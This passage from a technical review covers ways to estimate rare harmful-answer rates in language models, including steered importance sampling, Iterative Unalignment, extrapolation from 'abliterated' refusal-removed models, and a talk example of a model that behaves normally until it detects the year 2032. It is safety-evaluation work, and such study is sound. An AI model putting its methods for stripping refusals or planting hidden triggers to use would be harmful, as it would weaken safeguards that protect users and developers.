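The proposal model was barely more harmful than the tested model on one kind of request and less harmful on the other two, so importance sampling can't save many samples. Direct sampling with 1,024 answers would have had relative standard errors of about 19%, 16% and 62% on the three kinds of request.

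Liu and colleagues had an interest in showing that their own method does better. Risks of 0.25% to 4% are also high enough to estimate by counting harmful answers directly, and 1,024 samples may be too few to tune a proposal well. The result still shows that testers need to check how often their proposal produces harmful answers before they assume it will reduce the number of samples needed.

### When the definition of harm changes

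In another experiment, Liu and colleagues reproduced the missing-harm problem with a small story-writing model. They built a proposal distribution for stories with a toxicity score of at least 5, then reused its samples to estimate the probability of lower scores.

| Minimum score | Direct estimate | Importance-sampling estimate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0044% | 0.0045% | +3% |
| 4.5 | 0.0066% | 0.0053% | −20% |
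| 4 | 0.0122% | 0.0078% | −36% |
| 3 | 0.0289% | 0.0121% | −58% |

The proposal worked well for the original definition, but it gave too little probability to the milder stories that the wider definitions added. Testers who adopt a wider definition should therefore build a new proposal, even though relabelling the old draws would take less work.

### Other limits

Steering requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use this method on a commercial model through a standard API. Angell and colleagues suggest that future versions might work by only supplying the start of an answer and reading the token probabilities.

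Judge errors also distort the result, because importance sampling estimates the share of the tested model's answers that the judge would flag, including false alarms. A false alarm on an ordinary refusal can cause an especially large error, because the tested model gives such answers often, which makes their weights large. If the judge wrongly flags one refusal with a weight of 1 among 500 draws, the estimate rises by 0.002, twenty times the true risk in the first example. However, 500 draws may contain only about 250 flagged answers, few enough for people to read them all. Reviewers with less time should start with the answers that have the largest weights.

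Angell and colleagues also describe, but did not test, extensions of the method to reasoning models and conversations. For a reasoning model, the weight covers both the reasoning and the final answer. For a conversation, testers simulate the user and multiply the weights of the model's turns. In both cases, each weight is a product of many more ratios, which can make the weights more uneven.

### Estimates too small to count

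For one harmful request, Angell and colleagues estimate that Phi-4's risk is 5.0 × 10⁻¹², or about one harmful answer in 200 billion. This rate is too low to check by counting harmful answers. The 15.65 million answers in the entire 10,000-sample experiment would be expected to include about 0.00008 harmful ones, and a direct estimate with a margin of ±20% would require about 19 trillion answers.

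Such a low estimate is also very sensitive to harmful answers that the proposal did not produce. If it came from 500 draws, the weights of the harmful ones added up to only 2.5 × 10⁻⁹. One more harmful answer with a weight of 0.0005 would raise the estimate to 10⁻⁶, 200,000 times as high. For the same request, the estimate for Qwen2.5-7B is exactly zero, which means only that no harmful draw contributed to it.

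The draws support a lower bound on the risk. Weights are never negative and the estimate is correct on average, so by Markov's inequality the estimate reaches 20 times the true risk in at most 5% of tests. A twentieth of the estimate is therefore a 95% lower bound, provided that the judge never labels a harmless answer harmful and the testers fixed the proposal before the final draws. For Phi-4, that bound is 2.5 × 10⁻¹³. It holds even if the proposal misses some kinds of harm, but the draws give no upper bound, because the missed answers could have any total probability.

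### Iterative Unalignment

Angell and colleagues' selection method needs harmful draws to learn from, and these take many samples to find if the steered models rarely produce the event of interest. Iterative Unalignment, which Yang and colleagues published in September 2026, trains a proposal without any examples of the event. It also changes the model's weights instead of its activations, which gives training more freedom to shape the proposal.

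Training maximises

surrogate score − L × penalty.

The surrogate is a score that tends to rise as the event becomes more likely and gives useful feedback even when the event hasn't occurred. For an event such as "the text contains this word", it is the average log-probability of the word at each step. The surrogate only guides the search, and a separate yes-or-no rule determines whether each final draw counts.

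Yang and colleagues explain that a good surrogate must score every important form of the event highly. If it also scores some harmless outputs highly, the proposal wastes draws on them. If it fails to score one form of the event highly, the proposal may almost never produce that form, as in the failed example above.

The penalty is the KL divergence of the proposal from the tested model, summed over the tokens of each answer. It discourages the proposal from concentrating on a few easy ways to produce the event. Training adjusts L automatically, raising it when the weights become too uneven and lowering it when they are more even than necessary. Too small a penalty lets the proposal collapse onto a few outputs, which makes the estimates far too low, while too large a penalty leaves the event rare under the proposal.

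The method was designed for events too rare to measure by counting, which would take about 10¹¹ samples to estimate a probability of 10⁻⁹ with a relative standard error of 10%. To test it, Yang and colleagues needed events with known probabilities. Most of their 319 events require a particular word-like token to appear in the text. The model assigns that token a probability at every step, even when it isn't chosen. Adding up these probabilities until the token first appears gives an accurate reference value from ordinary samples.

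In tests on GPT-2 Small, an old model with about 120 million parameters, the events had probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ in texts of 50 tokens. To bring 95% of estimates within a factor of ten of the reference value, Iterative Unalignment typically needed about 1,100 draws and direct sampling about 92 million. Even with training included, Iterative Unalignment used about 950 times less computing time. The reduction in draws was generally smaller on Gemma-2, a larger model with about 2.6 billion parameters.

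The savings were smaller for more complicated events. The next table shows results for ten-token texts that had to contain three particular tokens, with the same accuracy target.

| Event | Probability | Direct draws | Iterative Unalignment draws | Computing cost compared with direct sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order, common | 0.26% | 1,156 | 96 | 59 times higher |
| Fixed order, rare | 0.00013% | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 35 times lower |
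| Any order, common | 0.66% | 455 | 256 | 146 times higher |
| Any order, rare | 0.00037% | 804,821 | 4,096 | 11 times lower |

Having to train the unsafe model makes the method wasteful for events that testers can easily count. Allowing any order also makes estimation harder, because the proposal distribution must cover every ordering.

These results show that importance sampling can estimate probabilities near 10⁻⁹ under favourable conditions, but they don't show that it can do so for harmful answers. None of the events was an answer that a judge labelled harmful. The surrogates closely matched the events, whereas a harmful answer can take many forms that no simple score captures. The longest texts had only 50 tokens, and a factor of ten is a loose accuracy target. The savings also can't be compared with the 10 to 20 times reported by Angell and colleagues, because the events and the measure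 of accuracy were different.

The amount of training required could be another obstacle. Training each proposal for a single-token event took 38,400 samples. If every StrongREJECT request needed its own proposal, training would take about 12 million samples per model, nearly four times as many as the experiment that drew 10,000 samples per request.

### Lower bounds from guided generation

Nazeri and colleagues obtain a lower bound without relying on random draws. They treat all possible answers as a tree, in which each branch adds one token. Their algorithm works as follows:

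1. Choose the most promising partial answer, based on its probability and on how closely the model's internal activations resemble those for harmful answers.
2. Extend it with each of the K most probable next tokens.
3. If the judge labels an extended answer harmful, add its probability to a running total and stop exploring that branch.
4. Repeat until half the computing budget is gone, then use the other half to complete promising branches with the most probable token at each step.

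As long as the algorithm counts each branch only once, the running total can't exceed the true risk, because the total includes only part of the harmful probability. A poor guide lowers this bound but doesn't make it invalid, and more computation can only raise it.

The proof assumes that a harmful partial answer remains harmful whatever follows. This holds for a rule that searches for forbidden words, which Nazeri and colleagues used in three of their experiments. It may not hold for a judge that reads the whole answer, since a later sentence could retract or correct what came before. However, a word search can flag a refusal that happens to contain a forbidden word.

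In one experiment, researchers sent Llama 3.2 3B a dangerous chemistry request and kept only the ten most probable tokens at each step. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, the lower bound on the probability of a harmful output was 4.3 × 10⁻⁷ at temperature 1.0 and 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ at temperature 0.2. For a related request to Phi-4 at temperature 1.0, the bound was 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁴. These bounds apply to the truncated sampling.

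Direct sampling with the same token budget gave a lower bound of zero every time. This is a weak comparison, because the published upper bounds imply that 1,000 tokens produced only about 11 to 95 complete answers. The true risk for the Llama request at temperature 1.0 could be anywhere from the guided lower bound of 4.3 × 10⁻⁷ to the direct upper bound of 5.2%.

A guided lower bound can show that a model exceeds a risk limit, but not that it is below the limit. The harmful answers the search finds can also help developers correct the model. But with K = 20 and 500 extensions, the judge has to label up to 10,000 partial answers, which is easy for a word search but a lot of work for a large model or a person.

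### Checking the weights

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted harmful answers that would carry as much information as the ones drawn:

effective sample size = (sum of harmful weights)² ÷ sum of squared harmful weights.

In the first example, 250 harmful answers with equal weights have an effective sample size of 250. If one of them had a weight of 0.05 instead of 0.0002, it would account for half the estimate, so the effective sample size would fall to 4. The relative standard error calculated from the draws is √(1 ÷ effective sample size − 1 ÷ k), so testers can see whether the estimate depends on a few answers.

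A low effective sample size is a clear warning, but a high one doesn't prove that the estimate is good. In the failed example, it would be about 250 in nearly every test. Liu and colleagues report a similar case with their story-writing model, for an event with a probability of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. The steered proposal had an effective sample size of 747, which suggests a relative error of about 4%, yet the spread of estimates across 40 runs was more than twice their average. Repeating the whole test is therefore more informative than calculating a standard error once, though even many repeats can all miss the same kind of harm.

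Another check is that the average weight of all draws, including harmless ones, should be close to 1, because the tested model's probabilities add up to 1. A large difference can indicate a mistake, such as calculating the two probabilities at different temperatures. It can also arise because the proposal rarely produces the ordinary refusals that make up most of the tested model's answers. This second cause does not harm the estimate.

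Testers can find missed harm by comparing two proposals, especially if they build them in different ways. Angell and colleagues mention prompting and fine-tuning as alternatives to steering. But the two estimates can agree and still be wrong. In the failed example, a second proposal might produce only the second kind of harm. Both estimates would then be 0.0001, half the true risk. Testers should also calculate the weight of each proposal's harmful answers under the other proposal. From a weight of 100, they could tell that the first proposal had missed the second kind.

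Testers can then combine the two by taking half the draws from each and using

weight = P(x | c) ÷ [½ × first proposal's probability + ½ × second proposal's probability].

If each proposal produces its own kind of harm half the time, every harmful answer has a weight of 0.0004, and the estimate is close to the true risk of 0.0002.

Drawing some complete answers from the tested model itself also limits how large the weights can get. If these answers make up 10% of the draws, no weight can exceed 10. In the failed example, this would reduce the relative standard error from about 2,200% to 680%, but 500 draws would still have only about a 0.5% chance of including the missing harm.

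The most direct check is to compare the importance-sampling estimates with direct-sampling counts on prompts that produce harmful answers often enough to count. Testers can also calculate the importance weights of the harmful answers that direct sampling found. Large weights show which kinds of harm the proposal undersamples. When direct sampling finds no harmful answers to a prompt, it still gives an upper bound on their rate, and an importance-sampling estimate well above that bound points to an error.

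Testers should choose these prompts before they see the results, and report how far the estimates fall above or below the counts. Yang and colleagues recommend measuring the error in factors of ten. Under the usual squared error, an estimate of zero is only 100% wrong, so a method that nearly always misses the event can appear better than one that occasionally overestimates its rate. In one of their tests, the method's largest improvement over direct sampling, as measured by squared error, was for the event it estimated worst.

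Good agreement at a rate of 1 in 1,000 does not guarantee good agreement at 1 in a billion, because the rarer risk may come from different kinds of answers, which the proposal may cover less well.

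## Extrapolation and staged sampling for rarer failures

Importance sampling fails when the proposal model rarely produces the kinds of harmful answers the tested model gives. Extrapolation changes the tested model in controlled steps until failures are common, measures their rate in the altered models, and projects the trend back to the unaltered model. Staged sampling instead devotes more of the sampling budget to partial answers that look likely to turn harmful.

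### Measuring where failures are common

Extrapolation uses two versions of a model, one safer than the other. For each token, the software runs both versions and combines their probabilities:

probability of token = L × (L ÷ S)ᵃ ÷ a constant.

L is the token's probability under the less safe version and S is its probability under the safer one. Setting a to −1 gives the safer version, and 0 gives the less safe one. Values above 0 exaggerate the difference between the two versions.

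Suppose a model answers with a single token, either harmless or harmful. The harmful token has a probability of 0.1% in the safer version and 1% in the less safe one. Each unit of *a* multiplies the odds of harm by about 10, so the rate first rises roughly tenfold per unit, which is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and then flattens as it approaches 100%.

Suppose that testers measure the rate and the slope of its logarithm at one value of a, then extend the line to the safer version. Without any sampling error, they would get these results:

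| Measured at | Harmful rate there | Expected failures in 1,024 answers | Extrapolated rate (true rate 0.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0 | 1% | 10 | 0.10% |
| a = 1 | 9.2% | 95 | 0.14% |
| a = 2 | 51% | 519 | 1.7% |
| a = 3 | 91% | 934 | 40% |

Measuring further along the line gives testers more failures to count, but the line eventually flattens enough to make the estimate unreliable. Testers therefore need to measure at a point where failures are common and the line is still nearly straight.

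### Logit-path extrapolation

Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, find that point by labelling answers at many mixtures of two models. They used Qwen 3 4B and an "abliterated" copy, from which someone had removed the internal direction associated with refusal. The method mixes the two models' token scores, or logits, in varying proportions:

1. Start with 95% of the original model and 5% of the altered one, and draw ten answers.
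2. Shift the mixture by five percentage points at a time until at least half the answers comply with the harmful request.
3. Work back towards the original model, drawing 13 to 100 answers at each mixture, until one produces no compliant answers.
4. Fit a straight line to the logarithms of these rates and extend it to the original model.

Pernice and Aranguri tested the method on harmful requests from HarmBench that Qwen never complied with in 100 answers. They checked how well it separated the requests that received at least one compliant answer in 100,000 from those that received none. The method matched direct sampling while using up to 30 times fewer answers.

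That saving applies to ranking prompts, not to estimating their rates. The measure of success, AUROC, is the chance that the method ranks a randomly chosen prompt from the riskier group above one from the safer group. A method that overestimated every rate tenfold would have the same AUROC. Some prompts may also be in the wrong group, because false flags add up over 100,000 answers.

Pernice and Aranguri also report better results than importance sampling, but they drew their importance samples directly from the altered model, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues used to keep the weights even.

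### Amplify, Locate, Estimate

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) describes a method that needs labels at only one point on the path. ALE amplifies failures with the formula above, using the model before fine-tuning as the less safe version and the fine-tuned model as the safer one.

To choose where to measure, testers draw about 128 answers at each of 13 to 23 values of a, without labelling any. From the token probabilities, they calculate the KL divergence of each amplified model from the base model. If amplification changed only how often the model failed, and not which failing or safe answers it gave, the divergence would be

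P × log(P ÷ q) + (1 − P) × log[(1 − P) ÷ (1 − q)],

where P is the amplified failure rate and q is the base rate. As P approaches 1, this levels off at −log q, so the height of the plateau would reveal the base rate. For a base rate of 1 in 100,000, it would be 11.5.

In practice, amplification also favours some failing answers over others, which raises the plateau. If it selected only one of ten equally likely failing answers, the plateau would be 13.8, the height expected for a base rate of 1 in a million. ALE therefore uses the plateau only to convert the divergences into approximate failure rates. It looks for three consecutive intervals in which the logarithm of these rates rises at a nearly constant slope, and measures at the upper end of the highest such stretch.

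Testers then draw and label 1,024 new answers at that point. Counting the failures gives the rate, and the failures' token probabilities give the slope. The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing answers, so its slope is the sum of their slopes. Dividing by the rate gives

slope of log P = average slope of log p(y) over the failing answers y,

where p(y) is the probability of answer y at the current value of a. For each token in an answer, the software takes log(L ÷ S) and subtracts the average of that quantity over all the tokens the amplified model could have chosen. Adding up these differences gives the slope for the whole answer. The estimate is then

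target rate = measured rate × exp(−distance × slope),

where the distance is the difference in a between the measuring point and the target.

### A test with secret tokens

In the paper's main example, Qwen3-8B completes a function that compares two secret tokens. Developers want a comparison that always takes the same time, because the running time of an ordinary equality test can leak information about the secret. Fine-tuning had taught the model to write the constant-time comparison, and a parser counted ordinary equality tests as failures.

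A sample of 2,000 answers from either the base or the fine-tuned model usually contained no failures, which suggests that both rates were below roughly 1 in 3,000. Measuring both rates by direct sampling took about 356,000 answers in total. The 95% intervals did not overlap, confirming that fine-tuning had made the failure rarer.

Reichherzer and colleagues first fitted a line by hand to four amplified points with 1,024 answers each. The line came within a factor of about 2.5 of both directly measured rates but did not fit at higher amplification. They acknowledge that this accuracy was partly luck. They then used the unlabelled scan to choose one of the same four points, a = 4.5, where a batch of 1,024 answers contained 124 failures.

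The fine-tuned model is 5.5 units from that point, so a slope only 0.2 too steep would make the extrapolated rate too low by a factor of three.

### How close the estimates came

For 37 of 41 targets, each a particular model version and coding task, the ALE estimate was within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. The typical error was a factor of about 1.4. The rarest targets had rates of a few in 100,000. The task was to write a short expression like the token comparison in 29 targets, and a longer function from CWEval, a public benchmark of secure coding, in the other 12.

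ALE mainly saves labels. On the short expressions, it needed 14,300 labelled answers, while importance sampling with a labelled search along the same path needed 56,100. Including the unlabelled scan, ALE generated 50,200 answers, only slightly fewer than importance sampling. The importance-sampling estimates were a little more accurate, typically off by a factor of 1.19.

Two of the four misses were on CWEval. One estimate was five times too high, and the other, for a task that converts a data file to another format, was about eight times too low. In all eight failures in that task's direct count, the code loaded the file safely but failed to catch an error. Training had suppressed a different mistake, the use of an unsafe loader, so there was little reason to expect amplification to make the remaining failures common. For another version of the model, the direct count consisted entirely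 of this same kind of failure and ALE's estimate was only 14% too low, but that count contained just five failures.

The result of 37 out of 41 is somewhat favourable to ALE because it leaves out a pair of model versions for which the amplified model failed in 698 of 1,024 answers. ALE gives no estimate when more than half the labelled answers fail, but Reichherzer and colleagues added that rule after collecting the direct counts for this pair. Without the rule, the estimates would have been 11 and 71 times too high, and the score would have been 37 out of 43. All 41 targets also had at least five failures in their direct counts, so the test provides little evidence about rarer failures.

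Testers can also use the labelled batch to compute an importance-sampling estimate and compare it with the extrapolated one. In one CWEval task, extrapolation gave 1.3 times the measured rate, while importance sampling gave about a seventy-fifth of it. In the pair that ALE left out, importance sampling was accurate and extrapolation was far off. A large gap between the two estimates is therefore a reason to collect more evidence, but it doesn't show which one is wrong.

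All the experiments used Qwen3-8B and short pieces of code, judged by a parser or executable tests. They don't show how well ALE would work for harmful answers to ordinary requests.

### Why the line can bend

The log odds between two possible next tokens after the same text are exactly linear in a, because the constant in the formula cancels. A failure rate, however, sums the probabilities of many answers, each made of many tokens, and no theorem guarantees that its logarithm is linear in a. Pernice and Aranguri describe the pattern in their data as empirical and warn that it may not hold elsewhere.

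Reichherzer and colleagues derive an exact expression for the curvature of the log rate:

curvature = variance of the slopes among failing answers − average token-level variance.

The token-level variance is the variance of log(L ÷ S) over the possible next tokens, summed along the answer. When it is the larger term, the line bends downward, as in the one-token example, and extrapolation from high amplification overestimates the rate.

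When failures differ in how fast they grow, the line bends upward and the estimate is too low. A reader's comment on Pernice and Aranguri's post gives an example with two insults. The tested model uses one insult once in a million answers and another once in 100,000, but the less safe model uses only the rarer one more often. Amplification makes that insult common and has no effect on the other. Extrapolation then gives a total rate of 1 in a million, but the true rate is 11 in a million.

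Collecting more answers at the same amplification can't correct this, because the missing insult doesn't appear there. ALE can estimate the curvature at that amplification, but the line may also bend at lower levels. Testers can check part of that lower range by counting failures directly at levels where they are less common but still frequent enough to count.

### Weighted Ensemble

Weighted Ensemble, which Liu and colleagues tested against importance sampling, does not need a less safe model. The tested model writes many answers in parallel, and the software pauses them at set points. It groups the partial answers by how likely they seem to end in the rare event, then copies some and drops others so that each group has about the same number of continuations. Each group's total weight stays the same and is split equally among its continuations.

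Suppose 1,000 partial answers start with a weight of 0.001 each. At the first pause, 10 look risky and 990 do not. The software continues 500 copies from each group, so each risky copy has a weight of 0.01 ÷ 500 = 0.00002 and each ordinary copy has a weight of 0.99 ÷ 500 = 0.00198. If 100 of the risky copies and none of the others end in harm, the estimated rate is 100 × 0.00002 = 0.2%. Direct sampling with 1,000 answers would have found about two failures.

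The estimate is correct on average however the software forms the groups, but poor grouping makes single runs unreliable. For example, if one ordinary copy also produced a harmful answer, it would add 0.00198 and almost double the estimate. Copies of the same partial answer also share an opening, so 100 harmful answers from 10 partial answers carry less information than 100 independent ones.

Liu and colleagues group partial answers by the model's internal activations early on, because the first few words may contain no visible sign of harm. Later in the answer, they group by the judge's score for the text so far. They estimated that a small story-writing model had about a 1.2 in 100,000 chance of producing a toxic story, using 14,336 samples per run.

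| Grouping | Efficiency compared with direct sampling | Runs that gave zero |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.18 times | 91% |
| Judge's score only | 0.38 times | 6% |
| Activations, then judge's score | 1.0 to 2.2 times | 3% to 9% |

Even the best version was only about twice as efficient as direct sampling, and the spread of its estimates between runs was larger than their average. That average was within 4% of the reference rate, but the reference rate had a standard error of about 28% because it was based on only about 13 toxic stories in a million.

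On Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 samples per run, Weighted Ensemble's advantage over direct sampling depended on how rare the harm was. Its estimates varied by 22% to 24% between runs for all three kinds of request. Direct sampling estimates would vary less than that for disinformation and harassment, but more than twice as much for illegal goods, the rarest of the three.

Testers can also reuse the samples if the definition of harm changes, because the tested model generated all of them. Under Liu and colleagues' widest definition of toxicity, estimates from the activation-based versions stayed within about 2% of the directly measured rate, while importance sampling greatly underestimated it.

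### Markov chains of rewritten answers

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, adapt a method from physics called transition path sampling. It starts with an ordinary answer and rewrites it repeatedly, favouring versions with a higher score for the behaviour of interest. For answers of fixed length, each step works like this:

1. Cut the answer at a random point and let the model write a new ending.
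2. If the new version scores at least as high, keep it.
3. If it scores lower, keep it with probability exp(b × change in score). Otherwise, return to the old version.

The strength b controls how strongly the chain favours high scores. After enough steps, an answer with score s appears in proportion to its ordinary probability multiplied by exp(b × s). With b = 0.5, for example, scoring ten points higher multiplies an answer's relative frequency by about 150. Testers know the factor exp(b × s), so they can divide it out. They run chains at several strengths and use the overlap in scores to join the results into one distribution.

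Dorman and colleagues tested the method with another small story-writing model. Its stories are for children, so they looked for text with an unusually high reading-difficulty score. They compared 4.2 million direct samples with about 8 million from the chains. Both sets took a similar number of generated tokens because each chain step rewrote only part of a story. The chains reached much rarer scores. The conference summary of *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* describes texts with properties estimated to occur once in a hundred trillion samples.

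Direct counting cannot check a rate that low. When Dorman and colleagues doubled the number of steps, some estimates for the rarest scores changed by almost 100%, but they think these estimates probably have the right order of magnitude.

Many of the rare texts scored as difficult only because they contained long nonsense words made of one repeated syllable, and the reading formula counts letters per word. A chain guided by a harmfulness score could similarly drift towards answers that the judge wrongly scores as harmful, so people would need to read some of the answers it finds.

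The score also has to rise gradually. If every refusal scores zero, the score can't steer the chain toward refusals that are closer to a harmful answer. Dorman and colleagues suggest using a smoother substitute, such as a reward model. The method also requires a lot of computation, roughly a billion generated tokens for a single prompt.

### Rare inputs instead of rare answers

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study a different probability. Their models always choose the most probable next token, so each input has one fixed output. The randomness comes from the inputs, and the question is how often a randomly drawn input makes the model produce a particular token:

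probability = share of inputs x for which the model's output is token t.

This corresponds to an average rate over prompts under greedy decoding, whereas the methods above estimate the risk of individual queries. In a talk on the work, *Low probability estimation*, Hilton gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Inputs that trigger such a change can be rare in testing but become common later.

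Wu and Hilton tested two families of methods on transformers with one to four layers. Importance sampling searches for inputs that trigger the target token and reweights them. Activation extrapolation fits a probability distribution to the model's activations or output scores on ordinary inputs, then calculates how often that distribution would produce the token. One version splits each activation into a part related to the token and a remainder, then pairs every first part with every remainder. Ten thousand inputs give 100 million combinations, but this assumes that the two parts vary independently.

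Both families did better than random sampling, and importance sampling usually did best. Wu and Hilton remain interested in activation extrapolation because it doesn't require finding an input that triggers the failure. Developers might therefore use it to reduce failures that a search would miss.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) adds a splitting method for the same problem. The method samples activations from a fitted distribution and scores each by how close the target token is to becoming the model's top choice. It discards the lowest-scoring activations, copies the rest, and randomly varies the copies while keeping their scores from falling below the cutoff. It then repeats these steps with a higher cutoff each time. If 10% survive at each of six levels, the estimated probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

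The benchmark covers probabilities from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵, with reference values from 4.3 billion random inputs for each of eight input sources. An output with probability 10⁻⁹ would occur only about four times across that many inputs. Activation extrapolation gave estimates that were too high for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu's estimates were less biased, but their errors varied more from token to token. Parulekar and Liu attribute some severe underestimates to the fitted distribution, which did not match the extremes of the real activations.

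### Choosing how to score an estimate

Parulekar and Liu also found that importance sampling often gave estimates of zero for the rarest tokens, which seems to conflict with its strong results in Wu and Hilton's tests. Part of the explanation is that Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the known probabilities before scoring them. The adjustment can turn a zero into a positive number, but testers can't fit the formula when they don't know the true probabilities.

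Comparisons between methods also depend on the loss function, which sets the penalty for each error. The shifted-power loss that Parulekar and Liu propose is

weight × integral from q to p of (t − q) ÷ (t + e)ᵏ dt,

where q is the true probability and p is the estimate. The small shift e keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero, and k controls how strongly the loss punishes underestimates. The weight, qᵏ⁻², makes the same relative error cost about the same at any rarity. The table compares the penalties, with e set to 1% of the true probability for the shifted-power loss.

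| Loss | Ten times too high | Ten times too low | Estimate of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared relative error | 81 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Squared error of the logarithm | 5.3 | 5.3 | Infinite |
| Itakura–Saito | 1.4 | 6.7 | Infinite |
| Shifted-power, k = 1.5 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 16 |

Penalties are comparable only within the same row. Yang and colleagues warn that squared relative error favours estimates of zero. Itakura–Saito, which Wu and Hilton used, instead favours methods that overestimate.

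In Parulekar and Liu's experiments, their splitting method generally did best when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, but activation extrapolation did best when underestimates were penalized much more. Testers should therefore decide which error would do more damage before they compare methods, since a tenfold overestimate may delay a release and a tenfold underestimate may let an unsafe model through.

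### Working without the weights

Most of these methods need token probabilities or internal activations, which outside testers often can't get. Dorman and colleagues' chain needs only completions, but the service must let testers supply the beginning of an answer. Weighted Ensemble can also work this way if it groups partial answers only by the judge's score, though this raised its errors on Llama-3.1-8B from 14–26% to 32–61%.

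*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes RareTrap, a method that requires only sending prompts to a model and reading its answers. RareTrap uses a small open model to turn a list of 200 random numbers into a 40-token prompt. It sends 1,000 such prompts to the tested model and keeps the 100 with the most severe responses. It then makes small random changes to the numbers behind those prompts to build a new set of 1,000, and repeats the selection with a higher severity threshold. Each completed stage multiplies the estimated probability by 0.1.

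Eshra and colleagues looked for responses of at least 20,000 tokens, a failure that wastes computing resources. They estimated a probability of 1.3% for GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, using 1,900 prompts, and 0.034% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, using 3,700 prompts. In four configurations where they also sampled directly, the average RareTrap estimate fell within the interval from direct sampling.

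These probabilities apply to the artificial prompts, not to ordinary use. Generating the prompts with a different small model changed some estimates by up to a hundredfold. Anthropic's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts to Claude.

Applying the method to harmful answers would require a judge that gives finely graded scores. If more than 90% of responses are refusals scored zero, the cut-off for the top tenth is zero and the first stage filters nothing out. Eshra and colleagues note that tied scores can bias their estimates even in their current tests.

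### Comparing the methods

The table includes methods from earlier sections. The validated rates come from comparisons with direct counts or other reliable reference values, and many of the events were not harmful answers.

| Method | Access needed | Labelled or scored samples | Lowest rate validated | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | Prompts and answers | About 96 ÷ rate for a ±20% margin | Any rate, with enough samples | Finds nothing and gives only an upper bound |
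| Steered importance sampling | Weights and token probabilities | 500 to 1,000 per prompt, plus tuning | About 10⁻⁴, harmful answers | Misses harm that the proposal rarely produces |
| Iterative Unalignment | Weights and token probabilities | About 1,100, plus 38,400 for training | About 10⁻⁸, required words | Misses forms of the event that the training score ignores |
| Logit-path extrapolation | Logits of two models | 10 per search point, 13 to 100 per fitted point | About 10⁻⁵, for ranking prompts only | Misses failures that the altered model doesn't favour |
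| ALE | Token probabilities of two versions | 1,024, plus an unlabelled scan | A few in 100,000, insecure code | Too high near saturation, too low for failures that don't grow |
| Weighted Ensemble | Activations, or the ability to continue partial answers | 1,024 to 14,336 per run | About 10⁻⁵, toxic stories; 0.25%, harmful answers | Varies widely when harm follows harmless-looking openings |
| Markov chain | Ability to continue partial answers | About 8 million | No lower than about 10⁻⁶, difficult text | Moves slowly or finds answers that fool the score |
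| Activation splitting | Activations | No judge needed | About 10⁻⁹, single tokens in tiny models | Fitted activations don't match real extremes |
| RareTrap | Prompts and answers | 200 to 3,700 | Four matches with direct counts; lowest estimate about 2 in 10,000 | Result depends on the artificial prompts |

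## From test prompts to deployment traffic

A residual rate measures how often a model responds harmfully to the prompts that testers chose. To estimate how many harmful outputs the model will produce in use, developers also need to know how many requests will arrive and how risky those requests are.

### Expected harmful outputs per day

For one kind of request, the expected number of harmful outputs per day is

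requests per day × share of requests of that kind × average rate for that kind.

Take a hypothetical service that receives a billion requests a day. If one request in 1,000 asks for something harmful, and the average rate on those requests is 0.0001, the expected number is

1,000,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.0001 = 100 harmful outputs per day.

If these outputs occur independently, the count will be between 80 and 120 on about 95% of days.

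A billion is a realistic volume, since Angell and colleagues note that people query language models billions of times a day. The share and the rate are harder to estimate, and their errors multiply. If the share could be off by a factor of two in either direction and the rate by a factor of three, the true number could be from about 17 to 600.

The calculation also has to include requests that don't ask for anything harmful. The same service receives 999 million of these a day. If one in 10 million leads to a harmful output, that adds about another 100 harmful outputs a day, and a test that used only harmful requests would miss about half the total.

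### Replaying real conversations

A developer with records of past conversations can measure the share and the rate together. OpenAI does this with a method it calls Deployment Simulation. It replaces the older model's answers in recent conversations with answers from the new model, then counts the undesired behaviour. After release, OpenAI can repeat the count on live traffic and compare the result with the forecast.

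*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) presents the method as a way to turn safety evaluations into forecasts that developers can check. The paper reports a study of GPT-5.4 that used the method to predict whether the rates of different kinds of misbehaviour would rise or fall. For rates that changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the prediction was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a forecast from deliberately difficult prompts.

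The evidence on the size of the changes is weaker. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* found that, among categories with large changes, simulating deployment had a smaller error than using the previous model's production rate in 8 of 11, and a smaller error than using difficult prompts in 4 of 4. If simulation and the previous rate were equally accurate, simulation would still do better in at least 8 of 11 categories about 11% of the time by chance. Selecting categories with large changes also puts the previous rate at a disadvantage, because that rate is a good forecast only when little changes.

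Replaying conversations works poorly for rare harm because, as Eshra and colleagues point out, the method loses resolution as events become rarer. A blog post, The Daily Pac's *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026), puts the limit at one in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, a behaviour at that limit would occur 5,000 times daily. The 100 harmful outputs in the example are one in 10 million requests, fifty times rarer. For harm this rare, developers have to estimate the share from their logs and the rate from separate tests on relevant prompts.

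The replayed conversations also contain the older model's earlier answers, and a user might have replied differently to the new model. Tool use is even harder to replay, because testers may have to recreate the files and services the model was working with. Outsiders without access to logs can start from public collections of chats, but *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* cautions that these cannot replace representative traffic.

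### The same request in other words

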